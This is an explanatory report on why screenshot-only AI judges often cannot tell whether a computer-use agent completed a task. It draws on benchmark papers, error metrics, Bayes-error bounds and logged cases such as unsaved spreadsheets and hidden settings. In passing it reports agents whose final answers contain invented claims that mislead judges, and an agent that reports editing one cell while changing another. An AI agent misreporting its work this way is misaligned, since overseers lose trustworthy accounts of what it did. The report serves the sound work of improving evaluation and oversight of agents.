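# Why screenshots often cannot show whether a computer-use agent finished its task

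## How computer tasks are judged from screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives images of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Developers measure the progress of such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks such as filling in web forms, editing documents and changing settings. After each attempt, a second AI model often judges from screenshots whether the agent did what the instruction asked. This model sometimes accepts failed work, either because the deciding fact never appeared on the screen or because the model overlooked it.

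*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a formula in a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet, where the result must end up in the file. In one run, the agent types the correct formula but closes the window before saving. A judge working from screenshots receives the instruction and images showing the open workbook, the formula in its cell, and the screen after the window has closed. The run looks correct "frame by frame", in the paper's words, but the file on disk lacks the formula, so the benchmark's script, which reads the file, fails the run. The judge has to reach the same verdict without opening the file.

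A trajectory is the record of one run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation, each a is an action and each r is the agent's written reasoning for that action. In its web tasks, an observation contains a screenshot and two text versions of the page. One is the browser's structured representation of the page, and the other is the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements like those used by screen readers. Many trajectories contain less. For instance, OpenAI's agent Operator does not supply its intermediate reasoning, and some other agents return no final answer. Trajectories can also be long. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,373 judging tasks built from recordings of people working on desktop computers, and the median item has 121 steps.

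In this report, a judge is a model that takes a task and an agent's trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. A passive judge uses only the record it is given, usually screenshots.

### Why models do the judging

The alternative in the spreadsheet example was a state check, which is a script for one task that reads the machine state and returns pass or fail. The machine state is everything the computer or server holds after the run, including saved files, settings and records. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. When the agent stops, the system does some post-processing, copies the relevant data out of the virtual machine (such as the final spreadsheet or the browser's cookies) and runs an evaluation function on it. One check tests whether Amazon's cookies are gone from Chrome. Nine of the paper's authors, all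 with a computer-science background, prepared the tasks and scripts by hand, producing 134 different evaluation functions. Some checks required reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird.

A state check does not always measure the state the agent left behind. For example, OSWorld's post-processing can save files to make them easier to retrieve. If a task's configuration includes this step, an agent that did not save its work could still pass.

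*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares state checks and screenshot judges using two formulas. A state check computes F_T(machine state), where each task T needs its own function. A screenshot judge computes G(T, screenshots), where the same function G serves every task and takes the task as an input. The screenshot judge therefore doesn't need a new function for each task, but it doesn't receive the machine state as an input.

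Writing such scripts takes considerable work, and for some tasks it is not clear what the script should look for. *AgentHorizon* (Lù and colleagues) gives the examples of a valid spreadsheet with its records in a different order and a logo that satisfies the user without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* that having to handcraft evaluation functions limits how varied a benchmark's tasks and environments can be.

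Human reviewers can judge tasks that have several valid outcomes, but they are slow. For *AgentHorizon*, reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 pairings of an instruction with a recording, or about 15 minutes each. Web trajectories tend to be shorter, but careful studies have more than one person review each run, which multiplies the work. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had at least two annotators label every run of six agents on 300 web tasks, with a third to settle conflicts.

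On the live web, a state check may not be possible at all. In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested their agent on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, none of which they hosted. Outside researchers have no access to the databases behind such sites. They can check what the page shows, but these checks quickly go out of date because sites change their functions and addresses. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were either no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Answers also change. He and colleagues could attach a complete and reasonably stable answer to only 22.3% of their questions. For the rest (summaries, flight prices, questions with many acceptable answers), they could list only possible answers.

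### What each design shows the judge

Passive judges differ mainly in which parts of the trajectory the model receives. In most of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the judge received only the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot. Their preliminary tests had suggested that adding earlier screenshots brought no improvement, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly. One version of the judge passed the screenshot directly to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. In another, one model described the screenshot in words, and a second model judged from the description and the actions. The describing model did not receive the instruction, because having it made the model more likely to report page details that fit the task but were not in the screenshot.

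For the spreadsheet run, the last screenshot would show a desktop with no workbook on it. The judgment would depend entirely on the action list, where an attentive reader might notice that the agent issued no save command before closing the window.

He et al. gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, varying k from one to the whole trajectory. Agreement with human reviewers improved as k grew. The judge did not receive a list of the agent's actions. That makes sense for the tasks they had in mind, such as finding a product's price, because the judge can check the answer against the page that should support it. In the spreadsheet run, leaving out the actions would remove the only hint that the agent had not saved its work.

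WebJudge, the method of Xue and colleagues, responds to weaknesses in both of these designs. A judge that sees only the final screenshot misses what happened on the way, while a judge that sees all of them may receive more material than the model can handle. WebJudge therefore works in steps:

1. A model reads the task description and extracts key points, the requirements that a successful run must meet. For a restaurant search these could be the location and the rating.
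2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots at or above a threshold go forward.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full action list, and answers success or failure.

The judge does not use the agent's final answer, because some agents do not return one and Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contain invented claims that mislead the judge. Selecting screenshots takes more model calls as the run gets longer, so the same team trained a smaller model to do the scoring more cheaply. If the scoring step fails to recognise that a screenshot is important, the judge reaches its final verdict without it.

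These designs date from 2024 and early 2025 and use models that are now old, but newer designs still vary the same elements. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) first turns the task into a list of separate success criteria. It then scores every screenshot against every criterion, so that each criterion gets its own set of relevant images. In *AgentHorizon*, some judges receive up to 300 screenshots at once, while others run inside a coding tool and choose which screenshots to open. Judges of the second kind are still passive, because their tools give them access only to the recording.

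| Judge | Screenshots | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The last one, in most experiments | Task, action list |
| He and colleagues | The last k, up to all | Task, agent's final answer |
| Xue and colleagues | Those that score as relevant to the task | Task, key points, action list |
| Rosset and colleagues | The most relevant for each criterion | Task, criteria, action list, agent's final answer |

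No row contains the machine state. Adding it takes an inspecting judge, one that may query the machine after the run.

### Counting a judge's errors

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts that they treat as true. These come from a human reviewer or from a state check. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the reference labels say that it succeeded on 40 of them. The figures are invented:

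| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed runs that the judge accepts are false positives. The 4 successful runs that it rejects are false negatives. The usual measures all come from these cells:

- The false positive rate is the share of all failed runs that the judge accepts: 12 of 60, or 20%.
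- Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded: 36 of 48, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on successful runs (90%) and on failed runs (80%), here 85%. A judge that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, however the runs divide.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance. Judge and reference label agree on 84 of the 100 runs. Two raters who accepted 48% and 40% of runs at random would agree on 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 50.4% of them. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

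The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, while precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, so it can change even when the judge doesn't. If the same judge evaluates a weaker agent that succeeds on only 10 of 100 tasks, it still accepts 90% of the successes (9 runs) and 20% of the failures (18 runs). The false positive rate stays at 20% and balanced accuracy at 85%, but precision drops from 75% to 33% because only 9 of the 27 accepted runs succeeded. Kappa also falls, to about 0.40, while raw agreement hardly changes, at 81%.

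A precision of 70% in one paper and a false positive rate of 30% in another are different findings, and papers do not all use the same measure. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues chose precision for *AgentRewardBench* because they had in mind selecting successful runs as training data, where every false positive adds a failure to the data. *AgentHorizon* uses balanced accuracy. Rosset and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates along with kappa, and He and colleagues report kappa and raw agreement (0.70 and 85.3% for the full trajectory). A reader cannot convert one of these figures into another without knowing the share of runs that succeeded.

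### Absent evidence and missed evidence

All of these measures count a false positive the same way whatever its cause. The unsaved spreadsheet is a case of absent evidence, because success depends on the content of a file, which no screenshot shows. That content is part of the invisible state, the part of the machine state that decides success but does not appear in the screenshots supplied. Shi and colleagues give another example, a task to export a presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png, where the judge needs to know whether the file exists and what is in it. They sorted the 321 trajectories in their benchmark by the kind of verification each needs. In 192 the check concerns a generated file, in 89 it concerns a setting or other hidden state, and only 40 are of a type that can usually be checked from the visible interface. They assembled the set to emphasise cases that depend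 on invisible state, so the proportions are a poor guide to everyday computer work.

Judges can miss evidence of failure that is visible in the screenshots. One task in *AgentHorizon* asks for a logo with a triangle, made in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. During the 115 steps, the person doing the task draws a pentagon instead. They recolour and export the logo as requested, but the finished image still contains the pentagon. A judge that checks whether the work was completed, but not which shape it contains, will accept it. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges across several platforms, includes a similar spreadsheet case, a Calc run with a plausible formula and a completed save. The formula's result is zero, which contradicts the non-zero source data visible in the sheet.

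A judge with a stronger model or better-chosen screenshots could catch the pentagon and the zero. It still could not see the contents of the unsaved file, although it might guess correctly from the actions.

Some failed runs look almost like successful ones. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a paper on agents that improve from their own failures, describes three attempts to rename a Chrome profile to Thomas. In all three, the field shows the new name. Two runs fail because they stop while the field is still in edit mode, and the third succeeds because it clicks outside the field first. A clear screenshot shows whether the field is still in edit mode, though a judge may miss it. If the record omits that screenshot, or shrinks it until the edit mode is unrecognisable, the judge has no way to see the difference.

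## Why the same screenshot can show a finished and an unfinished task

A screenshot leaves out most of the computer's state. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows a total of 1,240. The cell may contain a formula that adds up the column, or just the typed number. If the task was to enter a formula, it is finished only in the first case, but both cases look the same on the screen.

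Let s be the machine state, and let f be the rendering process that turns a state into a picture, so the screenshot is f(s). Let G(s) be 1 if the state satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. Yang and colleagues point out that f is not injective, which means that different states can produce the same picture. No model can therefore recover s from the screenshot in every case, however accurately it reads the image.

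Information missing from a screenshot does not matter if it has no bearing on the task. For example, two states that differ only in an unrelated background process look alike and deserve the same verdict. The problem arises when two states, s₁ and s₂, produce the same screenshot, f(s₁) = f(s₂), but the task is finished in the first, G(s₁) = 1, and unfinished in the second, G(s₂) = 0. A judge that receives only the task and the screenshot has identical inputs in both cases, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong about one of them. A language model may vary its answers, but this doesn't improve its average accuracy on the pair. If it accepts the screenshot with probability p, it is right about s₁ with probability p and about s₂ with probability 1 − p, which averages to 50% for any p.

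The same argument applies to judges that receive more than one picture if we replace f(s) with r, everything in the record that the judge receives. If a successful run and a failed run leave the same r, no judge that has only r can tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks whose result depends on content the screen does not show. When a user wants a chart to look a certain way, the rendered image is the relevant evidence, and reading the file has no advantage. When the agent only has to read and summarise information, either the image or the file can work.

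### The lowest achievable error

How much this costs a judge depends on how often successes and failures leave the same record, and in what proportion. The lowest error rate that any judge can reach is

Err* = E[ min( P(success | r), P(failure | r) ) ]

P(success | r) is the share of successes among all runs that leave the record r, and P(failure | r) is the share of failures. A judge that sees only r does best by choosing the more common outcome, and its error rate is then the smaller of the two shares. E, the expected value, averages this error rate over all records, weighting each record by how often it occurs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits this formula to Cover (1968) and calls the quantity the Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate that any possible classifier can achieve.

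Suppose that 100 runs leave identical records. In 70 of them the agent saved the file, and in 30 it did not.

| What the judge does | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Rejects all | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Accepts each run with probability 0.7 | 21 on average | 21 on average | 42 on average |

The smaller of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.3, so accepting everything gives the lowest expected number of errors, 30. A stronger model can't do better unless it has more evidence or is allowed to abstain. Accepting and rejecting in the same proportions, 0.7 and 0.3, as in the last row, raises the expected number of errors.

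If the 100 runs belong to a benchmark of 400, and the records of the other 300 show whether the task was finished, the expected number of errors across the whole benchmark is at least 30 in 400, or 7.5%. A benchmark can therefore report high accuracy for its judge even when the judge's verdicts on one type of task are close to guesswork.

The formula applies even though the clock and the mouse pointer differ from run to run in real recordings. If the time on the clock has nothing to do with whether the agent saved, the probability of success is 70% at both 10:14 and 10:15. A model could memorise which clock times went with success in a set of old runs, but that wouldn't help it judge new ones.

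The choice of measure changes how the bound looks. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive the equivalent for the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy:

BER* = E[ ½ min( P(success | r) / θ, P(failure | r) / (1 − θ) ) ]

Here θ is the share of successes among all runs. For the 100 identical records, P(success | r) and θ are both 0.7, so both fractions equal 1 and the balanced error is ½. Accepting every run gives 70% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, which fairly describes a judge whose record contains no information about which files exist.

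### Stricter judges and judges that abstain

A developer who wants to avoid false positives can tell the judge to be stricter. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) has a version of the formula for errors with unequal costs, which the paper applies to fairness between groups. With a single group, each false positive costs α and each false negative 1 − α, and the minimum becomes

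min( (1 − α) · P(success | r), α · P(failure | r) )

In the example, the average penalty is 0.3α for accepting a run and 0.7(1 − α) for rejecting it. The two are equal at α = 0.7, where a false positive is weighted about 2.3 times as heavily as a false negative. Above 0.7, the judge should reject all 100 runs, which removes the 30 false positives but creates 70 false negatives. That may be sensible when selecting runs as training data, but the judge still cannot identify which 30 runs failed.

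The judge can also abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes, which goes back to Chow (1970). If an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, the judge should abstain whenever the probability of success lies between c and 1 − c. Under this rule, a judge facing the 70/30 records should abstain if the penalty for abstaining is below 0.3. If it is 0.2, for instance because a person can easily check the machine, abstaining on all 100 runs gives a total penalty of 20, compared with 30 for accepting them all. If it is 0.4, abstaining gives a total of 40, so accepting is better.

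More training doesn't make up for information missing from the screenshot. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, lists missing features among the cases where more training data will not make a model more accurate.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can output success, fail or abstain. When its findings don't settle the task, the judge abstains on a live machine, but on a recording it falls back on a verdict that a model gave before the detailed inspection began. This happened in 23% of the recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. That figure can include runs where the evidence was in the recording but one of the judge's several passes missed it, so it doesn't measure how often the deciding state was missing from the screenshots.

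### What a fuller record can establish

Extra evidence helps by separating runs that used to look alike. Suppose the judge in the example now also receives the action log, and 60 of the 100 logs contain the save shortcut. The agent saved the file in 57 of those 60 runs. In 13 of the other 40, it saved through the dialog box that appears on closing, which the log lists only as a click at certain coordinates. In the remaining 27, it did not save. The judge should now accept the 60 and reject the 40, which produces 3 false positives and 13 false negatives, or 16 errors instead of 30.

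Adding evidence cannot raise the bound, since a judge could ignore it. But an actual judge may do worse with a longer record if the extra material distracts it.

The 3 false positives remain because a logged save command shows only that the agent tried to save. The keystroke may have gone to another window, or the program may have opened a file-format dialog that the agent never answered. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on training desktop agents, notes that actions can have delayed effects and that superficially similar actions can lead to different states. Both points limit what anyone can infer from a list of clicks and keystrokes.

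Sun and colleagues call an observation of the task state "attested" and a record of what the agent intended or claimed "asserted". A file read and a screenshot taken after the relevant action are both attested. The agent's message that it has finished is asserted, and so is a screenshot taken before the action, such as one that shows the pointer on the Save button. Under their rule, the judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look next, but that evidence alone can't establish that a requirement has been met.

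In the OSReward recordings, each screenshot shows the screen before the corresponding action. If a recording of this type ends with the save command and has no later screenshot, it doesn't show the effect of that command.

According to the Linux manual's *close(2)* page, the operating system can report that a file closed successfully before its data have reached the disk, because the system may delay the writing. This matters mainly after a crash, since a program that opens the file while the machine is still running will normally get the new contents.

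A setting that is on in the final screenshot may have been on before the agent began. Earlier screenshots can show whether it was. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a verifier that requires visible evidence that the agent made the change. It also checks in fresh screenshots that fields the agent was supposed to leave alone still display the same values. Both checks work only for what the screen displays.

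Programs also display indicators of facts that would otherwise be hidden. Collabora Office's help page *Document Modification* describes a red icon in the status bar that appears while a document has unsaved changes. LibreOffice, the related program used in the spreadsheet example, indicates unsaved changes in the status bar, the save icon and the document title, according to a contributor to its bug tracker. A screenshot taken just before the window closes could therefore show that the formula was never saved.

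These marks are useful but not conclusive. Reports on the same tracker describe several ways in which they can fail:

- The status-bar mark can disappear when the window is narrow, although the LibreOffice save icon still changes.
- In the formula editor, typing one character and undoing it left the mark on "unsaved" with nothing left to undo, according to a LibreOffice user. A judge relying on the mark could reject a run that needed no further saving.
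- A design proposal for LibreOffice asked for a green tick that would appear for 3 seconds after saving. A recorder that takes one frame per action could easily miss a confirmation that short.

The unsaved-changes mark can also disappear when the task is unfinished. For example, an agent that saves the document under the wrong name clears the mark without creating the file the user asked for.

A later frame can show whether the formula was saved if the agent closes the document, reopens the file from the requested location and selects the cell. If the formula appears, the file contained it when the agent reopened it. The frame must also show which file is open, and the agent must not alter the file afterwards. If all 100 runs in the example ended this way, the judge could separate the 70 from the 30, and the bound would drop to zero. But a passive judge can't request such a frame, so it has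 one only if the agent reopened the file during the run.

### Why people can often tell by looking

People check computer work by looking at a screen and rarely read files with a script, which suggests that the screen is enough. Yang and colleagues partly accept this objection, because a user can often reveal hidden content by selecting a cell to see its formula or by scrolling to rows outside the window.

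A person sitting at the machine can choose what to look at next. They can click on a cell to see whether a total is a formula or a typed number, or open a folder to see whether a file is there. Each step adds a view that was not in the original screenshots, so the person has more evidence than a passive judge. A model allowed to scroll, reopen files and check them would be an inspecting judge and have the same advantage.

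In a fair comparison, the person judges from the same fixed recording. The bound then applies to the person too, because it holds for any method of reaching a verdict from a recording. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that even human evaluators find some tasks difficult to judge from what the screen displays.

### Evidence that is hard to read

Screenshot judges also make many mistakes that this limit does not cause. Suppose a judge makes 50 errors on the benchmark of 400 runs described earlier, where the bound is 30. It could avoid at most 20 of them, on average, by reading the same records better.

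An appendix to *OpenComputer* (2026), a project that builds software environments with automatic checks, describes failures where the judge misses a visible detail and failures where the screenshot lacks the evidence. In a dense spreadsheet, the difference between success and failure may be a single cell boundary, which a judge can miss when the grid lines are thin. A model with better vision could catch it. In a terminal, a text window for typing commands, a screenshot captures only one scroll position. Earlier output and the files on disk are outside the picture, so better vision would not reveal them. A judge can also overlook the mark that shows unsaved changes. One user complained on the LibreOffice tracker about a "tiny asterisk" that a casual user would hardly notice.

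Shrinking a screenshot can remove details that were previously only hard to read, as with the edit mode in the Chrome profile runs. In a 2025 paper, Ushio and colleagues describe a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Labelling the reduced photographs was harder than labelling the originals, and people's labels were more uncertain.

Nobody knows P(success | r) for a real recording, so it is difficult to calculate how much of a judge's error comes from each source. Disagreement between judges offers a hint. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan gave five models only the task and the final screenshot. The two strongest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with a kappa of 0.76 on macOS tasks and 0.66 on Windows tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest that when strong models disagree, the task may be ambiguous or the final screen may not show enough to decide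 it. One of the models may also have misread the image. Agreement doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient either. In the 70/30 example, two ideal judges would both accept all 100 runs and be wrong about the same 30.

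## Recorded cases in which the screen and the stored result differ

A developer has to know where the machine stores the missing evidence in order to give it to a judge. In the documented cases, the deciding evidence was a file the agent never wrote, a background setting, content outside the visible part of a window, a record held by a service, or an action that had not taken effect. Some of these cases come from logged runs, while others are brief illustrations that explain a type of failure without detailing a particular run.

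### Work that never reached the file

Besides the unsaved spreadsheet, Suh and colleagues mention two other failures that look correct in the screenshots. In one, an automated procedure edits an image in GIMP but never exports it to the file named in the task. In the other, a procedure adds a bookmark in Chrome that does not persist. Opening the target image would reveal the first failure, and reading Chrome's bookmark file would reveal the second. They describe each failure in only half a sentence, so both are illustrations.

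In GIMP, the save command stores an image in GIMP's own format, and a separate export command produces ordinary image files such as PNGs. The screen can therefore show that an agent completed a save even though the requested PNG is missing or unchanged.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, present ParaGUIBench, a benchmark of 233 tasks for several agents working at the same time on separate desktops. Some tasks originally asked the agent to reach a certain web page, which is hard to verify afterwards because the browser may have moved to another page. Yu and colleagues changed the instruction to "bookmark page X" so that their evaluator can compare the addresses saved in the bookmark file with the expected ones. This changes the task slightly, because an agent that finds the right page but doesn't bookmark it now fails.

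Unsaved work can leave a visible hint, as in a run logged by Shi and colleagues. The user asked the agent to mirror a figure horizontally. The agent flipped it in GIMP, but the final screenshot still shows an open save dialog. An inspecting judge tried to dismiss the dialog, then found an "Undo Flip Layer" entry in the accessibility tree and accepted the run. That entry showed that the flip had happened but not that the flipped image had been saved to a file, and the benchmark's state check failed the run.

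The judge noted that the instruction did not mention saving. Shi and colleagues think a request to edit an image implies saving it. Reading the image file would have shown whether the agent saved the flip, but the judge also had to decide whether the user wanted it saved.

A document can look complete while its exported file or internal formatting is wrong, as Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark covering desktop, phone and web tasks. For instance, an agent might export a report and then correct a figure in the open document, leaving the old figure in the exported file. A check that only confirms the file exists would pass this run. OS-Omni's evaluators can open office documents and examine their contents.

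The judge also has to read the right file. Yang and colleagues give a condensed transcript of a calendar import in which the copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar's store contained only 8. A week or month view could look normal if the six missing events fell on other dates. The user asked for events in the calendar, so counting those in the Downloads copy would give the wrong verdict. The checker in Yang and colleagues' system found that events were missing by reading the calendar's store. Its rules require it to reject evidence that appears only in a side file created by the agent.

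### Settings kept in the background

In one of Shi and colleagues' runs, the user wanted the media player VLC to hide its playback controls and keep them hidden after a restart. The final screenshot shows a window with only a title bar and a video area, so the controls were hidden, but it doesn't show whether they would stay hidden after a restart. That depended on the line `qt-minimal-view=1` in VLC's configuration file, which was present.

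The inspecting judge needed several attempts to find the setting. It first looked in a folder that did not exist. It then opened a related configuration file, which showed that the status bar was off but did not mention the minimal view. Next it tried to restart VLC to see what would happen, but its three clicks failed to close the window. Finally, it read the file that contained the setting. A screenshot after a successful restart would also have answered the question.

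Another user complained that Chrome opened a site called Funbrain at every launch. The first and last screenshots both show Chrome's general settings page and look the same. The inspecting judge had to confirm that nothing still opened the site, which took more searching than finding a single line. Chrome's preference files no longer mentioned the site, but a policy file or a desktop shortcut could also have opened it, so the judge searched those places too and found nothing.

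The screenshot judge in this comparison received only the first and last images. If the agent removed the site through Chrome's settings, an image from the middle of the run might show it doing so.

A judge that can read a setting can still reach the wrong verdict. A third user asked for Chrome to warn them about harmful websites. The state check required Enhanced protection, but the run had left Chrome on Standard. The security settings page shows which level is active, while an ordinary browsing window does not. The inspecting judge opened that page and still accepted the run because it took Standard protection to be enough. The instruction named neither level, so a judge could settle the case from the setting only if it knew which level the task required.

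### Content behind or outside the visible part

If someone corrects an entry in the column, the spreadsheet total from the previous section will update only if it is a formula rather than a typed number. Yang and colleagues show how a short script can read cell B7 and return either the stored formula, `=SUM(B2:B6)`, or the number. The display may also round a value, so 1,240 on the screen could be 1,239.6 in the cell.

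They also mention rows that are hidden or outside the window. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all cancelled orders, and a filter hides some of them. The visible table could contain no cancelled orders while the workbook still has several. Reading every row of the file, including hidden ones, would reveal them. The formula and hidden-row examples are illustrations, and neither comes from a logged run.

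Shi and colleagues report logged runs in which the content was out of view. In one, the user had a picture of a receipt and asked the agent to write the unit price of a set of pedal arms, as a number only, in a new document. The inspecting judge extracted the document's text, which was "15". It found no text-recognition software on the machine for reading the receipt, so it opened the picture in an image viewer, zoomed in and read 15.00. Checking this task took both the machine state and a screenshot, since the document was easy to read with a command and the receipt was easiest to read by looking at it.

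In another run, the final screenshot shows the result but not the information needed to judge it. The user had drafted a reminder to students who had not paid their tuition and asked the agent to fill in the recipients. The screenshot shows four addresses in the mail program's recipient field. These were correct, because a payment spreadsheet listed exactly those four students as unpaid, but neither screenshot showed the spreadsheet. Without it, a judge could not know whether a fifth student was missing.

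### Wrong values and wrong records

When an agent changes a record in an online service, the interface usually shows a message or an updated view. *LIVEUIBENCH* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how far that response can be trusted. It tests applications that an AI agent creates from a user's description and then continues to operate, for services such as mail, music and to-do lists. In 27 additional tasks, the evaluator follows one record through creation, revision and reopening, finding it by a fixed identifier and reading its fields separately from the interface.

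Zhang and colleagues explain the method with the example of changing an item's priority. If the user requests a new priority and the application displays an acknowledgement, that is evidence only that the interface responded. The evaluator has to check that the intended record contains the requested value. Reading the record also shows whether the application edited the original item or created a replacement, which could look identical in a list that displays only names and priorities, and can show whether the interface is displaying outdated information.

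Reopening the application is a weaker check. It can show that the service kept the information, but Zhang and colleagues note that a mistake can also persist. If the user asked for one priority and the service stored another, the wrong value will still be there after a restart.

Most of LiveUIBench's 500 main tasks use broader checks, which test whether the application called the right service and whether the saved information changed. These checks do not cover every detail of the saved values, so a wrong value could look acceptable on the screen and also pass the service check.

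Yang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to determine the status of 40 leads, or potential customers, in a customer-management system. For one lead, the agent relied on a record that a newer email had superseded, so the stored status was wrong. Even reading the stored status would not have revealed the error. The system's checker found it by working out all 40 statuses again from the original material. The agent then corrected the lead, and the run received full marks.

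Tasks that span several applications can contain errors that no single record reveals. Shen and colleagues describe a shopping task that may look complete while the cart or the budget record is inconsistent. The cart could contain the right items while the budget shows a plausible total that doesn't match them, so an evaluator has to read both.

Shen and colleagues built 18 applications, including a shop, a bank and a travel-booking service, so that such records would be available to inspect. They used these applications in 180 of the 300 tasks in OS-Omni's first release.

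An agent can also store the right value in the wrong place. Suh and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports entering a value in one spreadsheet cell but has edited another. Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful service call can affect the wrong record. Both describe the error in general terms, not in a particular run. To rule it out, a check must confirm that the intended record has the new value and that no other record has changed. A careful judge might see the misplaced value in a screenshot of a small spreadsheet, but a screenshot of a contact list might not show which of two people with the same name the agent edited.

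### Actions reported as done too early

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that connects a language model to the screen. This software takes screenshots, carries out clicks and reports the results to the model. The researchers confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications.

In one recorded case, an agent called UI-TARS-desktop was trying to send a greeting in WhatsApp. It had reduced its own interface to a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. The agent typed the message successfully, but when it clicked the send button, the operating system directed the click to the status window, and WhatsApp never sent the message. The agent had clicked the coordinates where it saw the button, and its software had not checked which window would receive the click.

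An action log would contain the typed text and a click in the right place, so the run would look finished even though the message was not sent. A later screenshot of the conversation would probably reveal this, because unsent text stays in the input field. If the recording ended with the click, the judge would have to check the conversation itself.

In other cases, the screen and the stored result differ because the model, the program's display and the software that performs the actions run at different speeds. The software may report success before the interface has changed, or a request may time out after the agent has moved on. Suh and colleagues look for a similar error, in which a program saves a file and closes the application before the write has finished. A judge can check for such errors by waiting and then looking again at the page, file or record.

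Shao and colleagues classed 18.2% of their failures, or about 61, as synchronisation failures. This category covers premature or outdated feedback, but also software that mishandles errors or expired resources. Such mishandling occurred in 23 of the 40 applications, so it accounts for at least 23 of the 61 failures, which leaves at most 38 cases of premature or outdated feedback.

### Finished work that looks unfinished

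The screen can also make a successful run look like a failure. In a run from Shi and colleagues, the user wanted to copy customer numbers into a new spreadsheet column and add zeros in front until each had seven digits. The agent changed the file through the command line while it was open in LibreOffice Calc. The Calc window did not refresh, so the final screenshot showed the old contents. But the new column in the file was correct. For example, 76 had become 0000076. Reading the file confirmed this, and reloading it in Calc would have too.

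The screen and the stored result differ in all five successful runs that Shi and colleagues present in detail. A judge using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored each run from its first and last screenshots, and a score above 0.8 counted as success. All five runs scored below that threshold, but an inspecting judge built on the same model accepted them all.

| Task | Score from screenshots | Where the deciding evidence was |
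|---|---|---|
| Copy customer numbers and pad them to seven digits | 0.00 | The spreadsheet file |
| Stop Chrome from opening Funbrain at launch | 0.10 | Chrome's preferences, policy files and shortcuts |
| Write the price from a receipt into a document | 0.55 | The document and the picture of the receipt |
| Hide VLC's controls permanently | 0.75 | VLC's configuration file |
| Address a reminder to students who had not paid | 0.75 | The payment spreadsheet |

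Missing evidence can therefore lead a judge to reject finished work as well as to accept failed work. Rejection is especially likely when the judge treats anything it cannot confirm as unfinished. The two scores of 0.75 may have reasonably reflected doubt, since the screenshots showed part of what the user wanted, but they fell below the threshold and were counted as rejections.

The screen can be more current than the stored file, because a program can hold newer information in memory than on disk. Suh and colleagues found three cases in which their inspecting judge rejected a run that a human annotator considered successful. In two of them, the judge had read outdated values from saved files. An open window can also be older than the file on disk. When the screen and the file differ, the judge must check which one the task concerns and whether the program has unsaved changes.

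In another run, the user asked for full-screen video in VLC, and the agent switched it on. The final screenshot shows a menu and a progress bar, which VLC can display temporarily over a full-screen video. The inspecting judge took them as a sign that the video was still in a window and rejected the run without using its tools. The benchmark's script compared the size of the VLC window with the size of the screen and passed the run.

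### How often failures go unnoticed

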